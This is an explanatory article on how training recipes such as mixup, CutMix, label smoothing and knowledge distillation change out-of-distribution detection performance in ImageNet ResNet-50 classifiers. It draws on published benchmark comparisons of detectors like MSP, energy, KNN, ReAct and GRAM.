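# How data augmentation, mixup and knowledge distillation affect out-of-distribution detection

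## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and what is a training recipe?

An image classifier picks one answer from a fixed list of classes, even when the picture shows something that is not on the list. An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each input and flags the input as unfamiliar when the score falls below a threshold. Most detectors in use are post-hoc, which means that they compute the score from an already trained classifier, so their quality can depend on how that classifier was trained. Torchvision, the model library of the PyTorch software, distributes two sets of weights for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, both trained on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Xiong, Xu and Yao, in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured a classification accuracy of 76.2% for the older weights and 80.9%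 for the newer ones. With the same detector, however, a familiar image scored higher than an unfamiliar one 83.0% of the time with the older weights and only 72.8% of the time with the newer. Guessing gives 50%, so the more accurate network lost nearly a third of the margin over chance. The two networks differ in their training recipe, which is everything about training except the architecture and the dataset.

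### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the classes in the classifier's training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from other classes or sources. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a widely used benchmark, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. For images, the class usually determines which label applies. If a classifier is trained on animals, including dogs, a car is OOD, but a dog is still ID even if the image is blurry or its pixels are otherwise unusual. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies a stricter rule, under which an image is OOD only if it contains no object from any training class, even in the background.

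Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes closely and far-OOD inputs resemble them little. For a small dataset, meaning is enough to draw the line. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of tiny images (airplanes, birds, trucks and so on), so pictures of other objects are near and handwritten digits are far. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much of the visual world that Zhang and colleagues found such a division ambiguous, and they grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. These are the usual five:

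| Test set | Group | Images | Contents | Images that show a training class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 49,000 | 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection around ImageNet-1K | 41.6% |
| NINCO | near | 5,879 | 64 classes, every image checked by hand | none, by design |
| iNaturalist | far | 10,000 | 110 plant species | 2.5% |
| Textures | far | 5,640 | 47 kinds of surface pattern | 25.6% |
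| OpenImage-O | far | 17,632 | varied photographs from Flickr, picked one by one | 4.9% |

The grouping into near-OOD and far-OOD is a convention. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) cites a different grouping that counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD, so "near-OOD performance" in two papers may refer to different images.

The last column matters because images that contain an ImageNet-1K object lower the detection scores of good classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the older sets and counted those with such an object. In one of their examples, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognises the oranges with high confidence, which counts as a failure to detect, whereas a weaker ResNet-50 predicts "squirrel monkey" with low confidence,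 which counts as a detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues were comparing architectures, but the same bias could lower the score of any recipe that makes a network more accurate. When two recipes differ in accuracy, a gap on NINCO is therefore better evidence than a gap on SSB-hard.

### Measuring a detector

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose a detector gives three ID images the scores 20, 16 and 12, and three OOD images the scores 15, 10 and 8. The ID image scores higher in eight of the nine possible ID-OOD pairs, all except 12 against 15, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves.

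FPR95 measures a detector's errors at a single threshold. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only three ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold is 12. The detector then accepts only the OOD image with score 15, and FPR95 is one third. FPR95 is sensitive to the lowest ID scores. If the 12 dropped to 9, AUROC would fall from 0.89 to 0.78, but FPR95 would double to two thirds.

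Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 5 from all six numbers, or doubling them, changes neither. A recipe that lowers every score by the same amount therefore doesn't harm detection. Detection gets worse only if some ID inputs fall below OOD inputs that they used to score above.

Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Both versions of FPR95 happen to equal one third in the six-score example, but in general they differ, so comparing figures from different papers requires checking which class each paper treats as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that AUROC doesn't change when the positive class is switched and the sign of the scores is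 reversed.

### The scores

A classifier has two parts. A feature extractor G, which holds nearly all the layers, turns an image x into a vector f, the penultimate features. A last linear layer with weights W and biases b turns f into one raw score per class, the logits v. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities p that add up to 1:

```
f   = G(x)
v   = W f + b
p_j = exp(v_j) / Σ_i exp(v_i)
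```

Four scores recur throughout the subject. In each, a higher value should mean a more familiar input:

```
MSP(x)    = max_j p_j                  maximum softmax probability
MLS(x)    = max_j v_j                  maximum logit score
Energy(x) = log Σ_j exp(v_j)           energy score
KNN(x)    = −‖z − z_(k)‖,  z = f/‖f‖   nearest-neighbour score
```

MSP is the oldest of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that classifiers tend to give lower top probabilities to unfamiliar inputs than to inputs they classify correctly. The top probability is unreliable as an absolute measure of confidence (their handwritten-digit classifier assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%), but detection depends only on how inputs rank relative to each other.

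The ranking also gets worse when there are many classes. A photograph of one breed of dog may split its probability among several similar breeds, which gives a familiar animal a low MSP. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed MLS for this reason, since one logit can stay high even when similar classes also have high logits. With MLS, the average AUROC rose from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the gain was only 0.14 points.

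The energy score is a smooth version of MLS. It always lies between the top logit and the top logit plus log C, where C is the number of classes. The name comes from physics, where energy has the opposite sign. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore use the negative energy as their score, and that is the quantity in the formula above. They also derived an identity that connects the three scores computed from logits:

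```
log MSP(x) = MLS(x) − Energy(x)
```

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar and an unfamiliar image have almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits leaves MSP unchanged but shifts MLS and energy by that constant. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly control the overall level of the logits, which is one reason to expect MLS and energy to vary from recipe to recipe.

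KNN ignores the logits. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, pass the training images through the network once and store their features, each scaled to length 1. For a new image, they compute the scaled features z and measure the distance to the k-th nearest stored vector, z_(k). They conclude that the method needs a compact feature space, where images of a class lie close together, and their results suggest that its performance depends heavily on training. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 29.2% for a network trained with the ordinary classification loss and 11.1% for one trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together. The contrastive network also trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) rather than 100, so the change in loss may not explain all of the improvement.

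Other detectors build on these ingredients. The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, uses the distance from f to the closest class mean, with distances rescaled by a covariance matrix that all classes share. Hybrid detectors combine features and logits:

- ViM, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, sets the energy score against the length of the part of f that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features.
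- NNGuide, from Park and colleagues, multiplies the energy score by the similarity of f to its nearest training features, giving more weight to neighbours that have high energy scores themselves.

Logits and distances are worth combining because each handles some inputs poorly. Logits can be large for inputs far from all training data, while distances are coarse in the narrow gaps between classes, where near-OOD inputs tend to fall.

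Activation-shaping detectors alter f before the last layer and then compute an ordinary score, usually energy. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that OOD images produce a few abnormally large activations in a ResNet-50. They cap every activation at a ceiling, typically the 90th percentile of the values on ID data, and recompute the logits. This cut FPR95 on ImageNet from 58.4% to 31.4%, but accuracy drops by about one point if the capped network is also used for classification. ASH removes some activations and rescales the rest, and SCALE rescales without removing any. All three rely on a pattern of activations that may not appear in every trained network.

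### New classes and ordinary mistakes

A low score can be a sign that an input is OOD or that the classifier has misclassified an ID input. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting these as two separate tasks. The tasks are easy to confuse because MSP is used for both.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how far they overlap. It tested detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, and split the ID images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. MSP separated correctly classified images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but its AUROC was only 67.7% for wrongly classified images. For KNN, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from layers throughout the network, reached 89.7% on both and was no better than chance at finding the classifier's errors.

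The AUROC over all ID images is the average of the AUROC for correctly classified images and the AUROC for misclassified ones, weighted by accuracy. A recipe that does nothing except turn some wrong answers into right ones will therefore raise the AUROC of MSP slightly. With the MSP figures above, a rise in accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9% adds about 1.1 points. Much larger changes, in either direction, have to come from the scores themselves changing.

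### What a recipe contains

Krumpl and colleagues describe a recipe as the choice of augmentations, loss, schedule and regularisation. The schedule includes the number of epochs and the learning rate. Regularisation includes weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. Many recipes also keep a running average of the weights and use it for the final network. Only the parts of a recipe that change the images or their labels need formulas.

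The starting point is the cross-entropy loss. The label y is a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and the loss is

```
CE(y, p) = −Σ_j y_j log p_j
```

With such a label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the true class's logit and the others grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

**Label-preserving augmentation** replaces an image x with an altered version and keeps its label y. Random erasing blanks out a random patch. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen operation, such as a change of brightness, at a random strength. RandAugment applies several operations in a row. AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image. Unlike mixup, it uses only one original image, so the label stays the same.

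**Mixup** trains on weighted averages of two images, x_a and x_b, and averages their labels in the same way:

```
x_mix = λ x_a + (1 − λ) x_b
y_mix = λ y_a + (1 − λ) y_b,   0 ≤ λ ≤ 1
```

Here λ is the weight of the first image. Some papers, including Xiong and colleagues, attach λ to the second image, which only swaps the roles. The training program draws λ at random, usually from a Beta distribution. If x_a is a dog, x_b is a cat and λ is 0.7, the result is an overlay of the two images with the target "0.7 dog, 0.3 cat". The loss on that overlay is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and a larger gap increases the loss.

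**CutMix** pastes a rectangle from one image into another. M is a mask with 1 where the pixels of x_a remain and 0 where those of x_b replace them, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and λ is now the share of the area that x_a keeps:

```
x_cut = M ⊙ x_a + (1 − M) ⊙ x_b
y_cut = λ y_a + (1 − λ) y_b
```

Every pixel of a CutMix image comes from a real photograph, whereas every pixel of a mixup image is a blend.

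**Label smoothing** leaves the image alone and moves a small share β of the target from the true class to all C classes equally:

```
y_smooth = (1 − β) y + β/C
```

A typical β is 0.1. With 1,000 classes, the true class then has a target of 0.9001 and every other class has a target of 0.0001. The loss is now lowest when the true logit exceeds each of the others by a finite amount, log(9001) or about 9.1.

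**Knowledge distillation** trains one network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Those probabilities are often so close to 0 and 1 that they carry little beyond the predicted class. Distillation therefore softens them with a temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax:

```
p_j(T) = exp(v_j / T) / Σ_i exp(v_i / T)
```

Logits of 10, 6 and 2 give probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003 at T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 4. At the higher temperature the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes becomes visible, for instance that a photograph of a wolf looks more like a husky than like a teapot. The standard loss adds a term for this match to the ordinary one:

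```
L = (1 − α) CE(y, p_student(1)) + α T² KL(p_teacher(T) ‖ p_student(T))
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_j q_j log(q_j / r_j) for distributions q and r, which is zero when the two are equal. The weight α sets the balance between the true labels and the teacher. Softening shrinks the gradients of the second term, and the factor T² compensates for this. Like label smoothing, distillation gives the student targets that spread probability over several classes, but the spread differs from image to image and depends on the teacher's training recipe.

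### Neural collapse

When training continues long after a network classifies its training images almost perfectly, its features tend to form an arrangement called neural collapse. The features of each class gather at one point, the class points end up equally far from one another, and each class's weight vector in the last layer lines up with its point. The degree of collapse might affect detectors that use last-layer features. An unfamiliar image that lands between tight ID clusters is far from every training image, which helps KNN and Mahalanobis, and it lines up with no weight vector, which keeps its top logit low. Collapse can also hurt detection because it erases differences within a class, so if the network maps unfamiliar images onto the same points as familiar ones, the detector can't tell them apart. A training recipe can change both how tightly the familiar images cluster and where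 the unfamiliar ones land.

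## How much does detection change when only the training recipe changes?

The two torchvision networks differ only in training recipe and perform very differently at detection, but one pair isn't enough to tell whether such a gap is typical. Krumpl and colleagues tested a broader set of 56 ResNet-50s, and any differences between them come from the recipe or from chance in training.

### The networks, detectors and test sets

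The networks come largely from an existing collection. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, gathered 48 ResNet-50s to test whether traits such as recognising objects by texture rather than shape explain how well a network copes with unusual images. They ruled out any change to the architecture, even a different activation function, and any training on outside data. The second rule matters for OOD detection too, because a network that has seen a larger collection may already know the classes it is supposed to find unfamiliar. Krumpl and colleagues adapted this collection. Their conference abstract gives the number of networks as 54, but their model list has 56 entries:

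- 1 baseline network with the original ResNet recipe.
- 15 networks with adversarial training, which means training on images with small perturbations chosen to mislead the network. A limit ε on the size of the perturbation varies from network to network.
- 22 networks with some form of augmentation, including mixup and CutMix.
- 7 networks with contrastive or self-supervised pretraining, followed by ordinary training of the classification layer.
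- 10 networks with modern recipes that combine many ingredients. Nine come from timm, a public collection of image models, and the tenth is torchvision v2.
- 1 network whose spatial filters keep their random starting values.

Nobody had optimised any of these networks for OOD detection.

Of the 21 post-hoc detectors, seven use only the classifier's outputs (including MSP, MLS and energy) and four use only the penultimate features (including KNN and Mahalanobis). Another seven, including ViM, NNGuide, ReAct, ASH and SCALE, combine the two. GRAM and one other use layers throughout the network, and the last uses gradients.

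The eight test sets are the usual five plus three that look nothing like ordinary photographs. Two of the three, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), are classed as extreme-OOD. The third, classed as synthetic-OOD, contains artificial images that imitate problems such as a failing sensor. Every combination of network, detector and test set gives one AUROC, 9,408 in all.

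Eight of the detectors have adjustable settings, such as the number of neighbours in KNN or the ceiling in ReAct. The usual values suit the baseline network, so keeping them would have put the other recipes at a disadvantage. Krumpl and colleagues therefore tuned the settings separately for each network, using a validation set with both ID and OOD images. They let ReAct's ceiling range from the 70th to the 99th percentile of the activations. If a detector does badly on some recipe, an unsuitable setting is therefore unlikely to be the reason. However, a user without OOD images could not tune these detectors as well.

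### Average detection by recipe

These are averages over all detectors and test sets, in per cent, for seven of the networks:

| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| Baseline | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| timm A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 | 57.85 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 | 58.89 |
| timm A1h | 80.15 | 75.69 | 69.05 |
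| torchvision v2 | 80.92 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

Krumpl and colleagues ran their tests in the OpenOOD software of Zhang and colleagues, so their FPR95 probably treats OOD as the positive class.

The v2 network scores 14.7 points below the baseline, which is well over a third of the baseline's margin over chance. The drop that Xiong and colleagues found with one detector is therefore not specific to that detector. Yet Gavrikov and Keuper found that v2 was the best of the 48 networks in their collection at classifying ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs of familiar classes.

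Modern training recipes often make detection much worse, but augmentations rarely do. All ten modern recipes score below the baseline, averaging 81.7% and ranging from 86.7% for timm A2 down to 74.3% for v2. Of the 22 augmentation networks, 17 are within two points of the baseline; the five exceptions include mixup and CutMix. Of the 55 networks other than the baseline, only AugMix and AutoAugment beat it, each by less than one point. Across the collection, mean AUROC tends to rise with accuracy up to the baseline's accuracy and fall slightly beyond it.

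timm A1 and A1h classify equally well but differ by nine points in AUROC, so accuracy can't explain the difference. They also differ in calibration, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy) of 8.7% for A1 and 43.8% for A1h. The only other network above 25% is torchvision v2, at 41.3%.

Calibration error is a poor guide to OOD detection, although measuring it needs no OOD images. For example, timm A3 has a smaller calibration error than A1 (6.6%) but a mean AUROC of only 79.1%. Over all networks, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC is −0.17, and Krumpl and colleagues attribute most of that correlation to the adversarially trained ones. Among the modern recipes, it is −0.07.

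Mixup and CutMix also change which ID images are wrongly flagged as OOD. With most recipes, detectors separate correctly classified ID images from OOD images about ten points better than they separate misclassified ID images from OOD images. With Mixup and CutMix, this gap almost disappears for every detector, so higher accuracy no longer gives detectors such as MSP the small improvement it normally does.

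### When the best detector depends on the recipe

An average over 21 detectors describes none of them in particular. The following figures from Krumpl and colleagues are the FPR95 of two detectors on iNaturalist, the test set of plant photographs:

| Recipe | ReAct | MLS |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.75 | 30.62 |
| Mixup | 40.46 | 57.70 |
| CutMix | 58.51 | 70.93 |
| torchvision v2 | 88.55 | 77.52 |

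ReAct's error rate is about 14 points lower than that of MLS on the baseline network, but 11 points higher on v2. This reversal shows a statistical interaction between recipe and detector, meaning that their effects don't simply add up. If they did, ReAct's error rate on v2 would be about 64% instead of the measured 89%.

ReAct does better than MLS with the baseline recipe and worse with v2, by 11 to 14 points in each case. Averaging the results for the two recipes hides this difference, giving 52.7% for ReAct and 54.1% for MLS. ReAct also leads with mixup and with CutMix, so testing only those recipes would have missed the reversal.

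Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to measure how much such interactions matter overall. The method adds up the squared distances of all the AUROC figures from their mean and divides the total among the possible causes. A cause can be a single factor, such as the detector, or a combination of factors whose joint effect goes beyond the sum of their separate effects. The right-hand column shows the same analysis without the near-OOD test sets.

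| Source of variation in AUROC | All test sets | Without near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| OOD category (near, far, extreme, synthetic) | 34.2% | 6.8% |
| Recipe and detector in combination | 21.1% | 33.9% |
| Recipe alone | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Detector and OOD category in combination | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| Recipe and OOD category in combination | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| All three in combination | 8.7% | 11.4% |
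| Remainder | 10.6% | 10.6% |

OOD category has the largest share because digits are easier to tell from ImageNet photographs than closely related animals are. Among the factors a user can control, the combination of recipe and detector has a larger share than the separate shares of recipe and detector added together. It is therefore more useful to choose a detector that suits the recipe than to choose either one on its own merits.

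The interaction between recipe and detector is larger than noise alone would produce. With 1,176 pairs of network and detector, noise would account for some of the variation. The F-value corrects for this by comparing the variation due to a cause with the remaining variation, after allowing for the number of combinations. A value near 1 means that the cause adds almost nothing. The F-value is 8.47 for recipe and detector, but only 1.16 for all three factors together. Krumpl and colleagues call the three-factor effect systematic, and it is statistically significant, but most of its 8.7% share is about what differences between test sets of the same category would produce anyway.

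Leaving out near-OOD raises the share of the recipe-detector interaction from 21.1% to 33.9%. (The accompanying text gives 33.4%, and 6.6% for OOD category, slightly different from the table.) Roughly two thirds of this increase is arithmetic. The shares must add up to 100%, so when the share of OOD category shrinks, the others grow even if nothing else changes. Scaling them up in proportion would bring the interaction to about 30%. Only the last four points suggest that near-OOD images had masked the interaction, as Krumpl and colleagues conclude, because nearly all detectors do poorly on those images whatever the recipe.

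The spread of results across networks shows more directly that near-OOD differs. It is smallest for near-OOD and often largest for extreme-OOD and synthetic-OOD, where one might expect every network to succeed. The training recipe can therefore determine whether a detector flags a handwritten digit as foreign to ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues hypothesise that the last layer discards the simple visual information that would distinguish such images, while earlier layers still contain it. GRAM uses those earlier layers and stays reliable on these test sets. For a user who expects only near-OOD images, the choice of recipe probably matters less than the overall averages suggest.

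### Which detectors hold up across recipes

For each network, Krumpl and colleagues ranked the detectors from 1 (best) to 21 by mean AUROC, then averaged each detector's ranks over the 56 networks. If all detectors were equally good, each would average about 11.

SCALE has the best mean rank, 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). GRAM's mean rank is 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). NNGuide, ASH and fDBD (which is based on how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes) also rank near the top, while MSP ranks low. A statistical test rejects the hypothesis that all the detectors perform equally well, but the intervals for SCALE and GRAM overlap, so SCALE's lead is uncertain.

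A detector with a good mean rank can still be unreliable when the training recipe changes. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all perform at or near their best on the baseline network, but their results vary widely on networks trained with other recipes. Results also vary widely for DICE, which drops the less important weights of the last layer, and GradNorm, which uses the size of gradients, and both perform poorly overall.

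The likely reason is that researchers usually develop and test these detectors on the baseline ResNet-50. ReAct caps the abnormally large activations that OOD images produce in that network. Newer recipes produce different activations, so the cap no longer removes the right ones. SCALE and ASH also depend on how activations are distributed in the baseline network, and choosing a new percentile can't restore that distribution when a newer recipe changes it.

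Selective publication probably adds to the effect. A detector gets published when it does well on the standard network, and some of that success will be a lucky fit to that network. Its results would then tend to fall on any other network, even if nothing about that network's training specifically interfered with the detector.

GRAM and fDBD vary less. Compared with the baseline network, they lose an average of 1.7 and 2.2 points of AUROC across the recipes, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 2.4 points, respectively. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both detectors depend little on how large particular activations are, since GRAM summarises relationships between activations in many layers and fDBD uses distances. Using features isn't enough to make a detector stable, since ReAct uses them too.

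The test sets may favour GRAM, because three of the eight are extreme-OOD or synthetic-OOD, the categories where early layers help most. GRAM might rank lower if the comparison used only photographs.

### Chance in training

The study has only one network for each recipe. Retraining with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images, would change the detection scores somewhat. Some of the effect that the analysis of variance attributes to the recipe therefore comes from the seed.

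In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained ten small ResNets on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed. All had similar accuracy, but with MSP their FPR95 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ranged from 65% to 78%. The ranking of detectors can also change between networks trained with the same recipe. ODIN, which modifies MSP with a temperature and a small change to the input, beat plain MSP by about 11 points on one network and lost to it by nearly 5 on another.

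On ImageNet the seed matters less. Fang and colleagues trained five ResNet-50s and five DenseNet-121s (another standard architecture), and found the ResNets more consistent. For the DenseNets, MSP's published AUROC, averaged over the four test sets, is between 81.9% and 82.4% for every seed. ODIN's average varies by a little over one point. RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the features, is less stable, with an FPR95 that ranged from 47% to 85% across five networks.

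The model list of Krumpl and colleagues allows a similar check. One of the 15 adversarially trained networks has ε = 0, meaning no perturbation, so it is in effect a second baseline. Its mean AUROC is 88.90%, against 89.07% for the first. The four networks with the smallest perturbations above zero range from 88.4% to 88.9%, with no consistent trend as the perturbation grows. Differences of around half a point therefore mean little. AugMix's lead of 0.65 points over the baseline is only just larger than that, but the losses of 5 to 15 points with mixup, CutMix and torchvision v2 are far too large to be due to chance.

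### The mix of recipes

The study compares published networks, whose training recipes rarely differ in only one way. The v2 recipe combines mixup, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a running average of the weights, so its low score can't be attributed to any one of them. Even recipes named after a single augmentation can differ in training time. The AugMix network trained for 180 epochs and the AutoAugment network for 270.

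A few entries come close to a controlled comparison. PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and similar pictures, appears with 90 and with 180 epochs. The longer run raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.2% but lowered mean AUROC from 88.1% to 87.3%. MoCo v3, a self-supervised method, appears with 100, 300 and 1,000 epochs, and its AUROC rose from 84.1% to 85.3% and then 85.6%. Longer training thus has no uniform effect, though the drop in AUROC for PixMix is not much larger than the seed effects.

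Two other entries, StyleAugment and one of the variants trained on stylised images, may well have the same weights. Their accuracy and calibration error are identical, and their mean AUROCs are 88.35% and 88.34%.

Adversarially trained networks make up more than a quarter of the collection, a large share for a technique that lowers accuracy. The most extreme of them has an accuracy of 54.6% and the lowest mean AUROC in the study, 70.6%. Gavrikov and Keuper analysed such networks separately because they often followed a different trend from the rest. Excluding them reduces the standard deviation of the mean AUROCs only modestly, from 4.3 points across all 56 networks to 3.8. They may affect the detector ranking more, because each counts as much as a commonly used recipe. The confidence intervals around the mean ranks also treat the 56 networks as independent, although many are closely related.

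The averages in the recipe table also give every detector equal weight, so the 14.7-point loss for the v2 network includes detectors that nobody would choose for it. The loss with a well-chosen detector may be much smaller. GRAM's average loss of 1.7 points across recipes suggests this, but that average covers many mild recipes as well as severe ones.

These results all come from a single architecture, apart from a small check on four vision transformers that gave consistent results. None of the 56 networks is listed as a student distilled from a supervised teacher. The closest is DINO, a self-supervised method in which the student learns to match a running average of itself without using labels. Its mean AUROC of 87.5% gives little indication of how distillation from a teacher trained on labelled images would affect detection.

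## Which parts of a modern recipe harm detection, and how?

To find the source of torchvision v2's poor detection, Xiong and colleagues trained new networks, adding v2's ingredients to the v1 recipe one at a time. Label smoothing and CutMix caused most of the harm, mainly by degrading the logits.

### Torchvision v1 and v2 under eight detectors

How much ResNet-50 loses between v1 and v2 depends on the detector. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD groups:

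| Detector | v1 | v2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | −0.73 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 82.46 | −0.85 |
| MSP | 80.63 | 77.01 | −3.62 |
| MLS | 83.02 | 72.84 | −10.18 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | −20.91 |
| ViM | 82.38 | 57.01 | −25.37 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | −29.80 |
| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | −30.44 |

GEN is a generalised entropy: it measures how widely the softmax probabilities spread over the classes. Like MSP, it uses nothing but those probabilities.

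The four detectors at the bottom of the table all use the energy score. On v2, energy is little better than guessing, and the detectors built on it also get worse. GEN loses less than a point, although its probabilities come from the same logits. The v2 logits therefore still contain much of the information a detector needs, and how much of it the score retains depends on the formula.

Of these eight detectors, NNGuide is the best on v1 and GEN is the best on v2. With the best detector for each network, the drop from v1 to v2 is 4.2 points, far less than the 14.7 points Krumpl and colleagues found when they averaged over all their detectors.

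With MLS, AUROC falls from 89.6% to 76.5% on far-OOD images and from 76.5% to 69.2% on near-OOD images. Xiong and colleagues found that AUROC with MLS also drops for other architectures, by 16.4 points for Wide ResNet-50, 8.3 for ResNeXt-50 and 8.1 for RegNet. For MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, it drops by only 3.0 points and even improves slightly on near-OOD images. The new recipe also barely improves MobileNetV2's accuracy, which rises from 71.9% to 72.2%.

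### One ingredient at a time

For the controlled experiment, Xiong and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet-1K with 200 classes. They trained for 100 epochs, repeated each recipe with three random seeds and averaged the results. The figures below again average near-OOD and far-OOD:

| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC with MLS | AUROC with KNN |
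|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| v1 + label smoothing | 86.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| v1 + mixup | 87.1 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| v1 + CutMix | 86.3 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| v1 + mixup and CutMix | 86.9 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| v1 + random erasing | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| v1 + TrivialAugment | 87.0 | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| v1 + adjusted weight decay | 86.4 | 87.2 | 85.7 |
| v1 + weight averaging | 86.4 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
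| v1 + longer training | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| v1 + label smoothing, mixup and CutMix | 86.9 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| v1 + all augmentations | 86.9 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| v2 | 88.1 | 82.0 | 86.6 |

The adjusted weight decay exempts the normalisation layers, and longer training means 200 epochs instead of 100.

With MLS, label smoothing lowers detection performance by 3.0 points and CutMix lowers it by 4.6. Random erasing and TrivialAugment each lower it by about 0.2. The three changes to the training procedure don't reduce it, and weight averaging even raises it by 0.8 points.

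When Xiong and colleagues write "mixup", they usually mean mixup and CutMix together, because torchvision uses both. Ordinary mixup on its own loses only half a point here, no more than a change of seed might produce. (Their main text gives 84.00% for the combination, but that row repeats the label-smoothing result. The supplement's figure is 85.09%.)

Torchvision also uses mixup in a mild form. For both techniques, the parameter α of the Beta distribution controls how strongly they mix. At α = 0.2, torchvision's setting for mixup, most draws are close to 0 or 1, so most blends are nearly one of the two originals. At α = 1, its setting for CutMix, all weights are equally likely, and at α = 10 most are near one half. Xiong and colleagues varied α for each technique:

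| α | AUROC with mixup | AUROC with CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.48 | 83.93 |
| 1 | 84.70 | 82.45 |
| 10 | 81.82 | 81.58 |

CutMix harms detection more than mixup at every setting, though they are nearly equal at α = 10. Mixup at that strength also lowers accuracy to 82.0%, so part of the drop in detection may come from a worse classifier.

Using these techniques together harms detection less than the sum of their separate effects. Label smoothing alone lowers detection performance by 3.0 points and the two mixing techniques together lower it by 1.9, but all three lower it by 3.7 rather than 4.9. Their effects may partly overlap.

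With KNN, no single ingredient lowers detection performance by more than 1.4 points, and the full v2 recipe does not lower it at all. Label smoothing lowers it by 0.3 points, less than random erasing or TrivialAugment (0.8 each), whereas with MLS label smoothing does more harm than either.

The experiment shows which parts of the recipe harm detection, but it does not explain the size of the published loss as well. With MLS, the v2 recipe lowers detection performance by 5.0 points on ImageNet-200 and by 10.2 on ImageNet-1K, where the published network has more layers, five times as many classes and 600 epochs of training. Longer training may matter more in combination with the other v2 changes than alone. Doubling the training time changes nothing under the v1 recipe, but under the v2 recipe AUROC is 82.8% after 100 epochs and 82.0% after 200. Nobody has repeated the one-at-a-time test at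 600 epochs.

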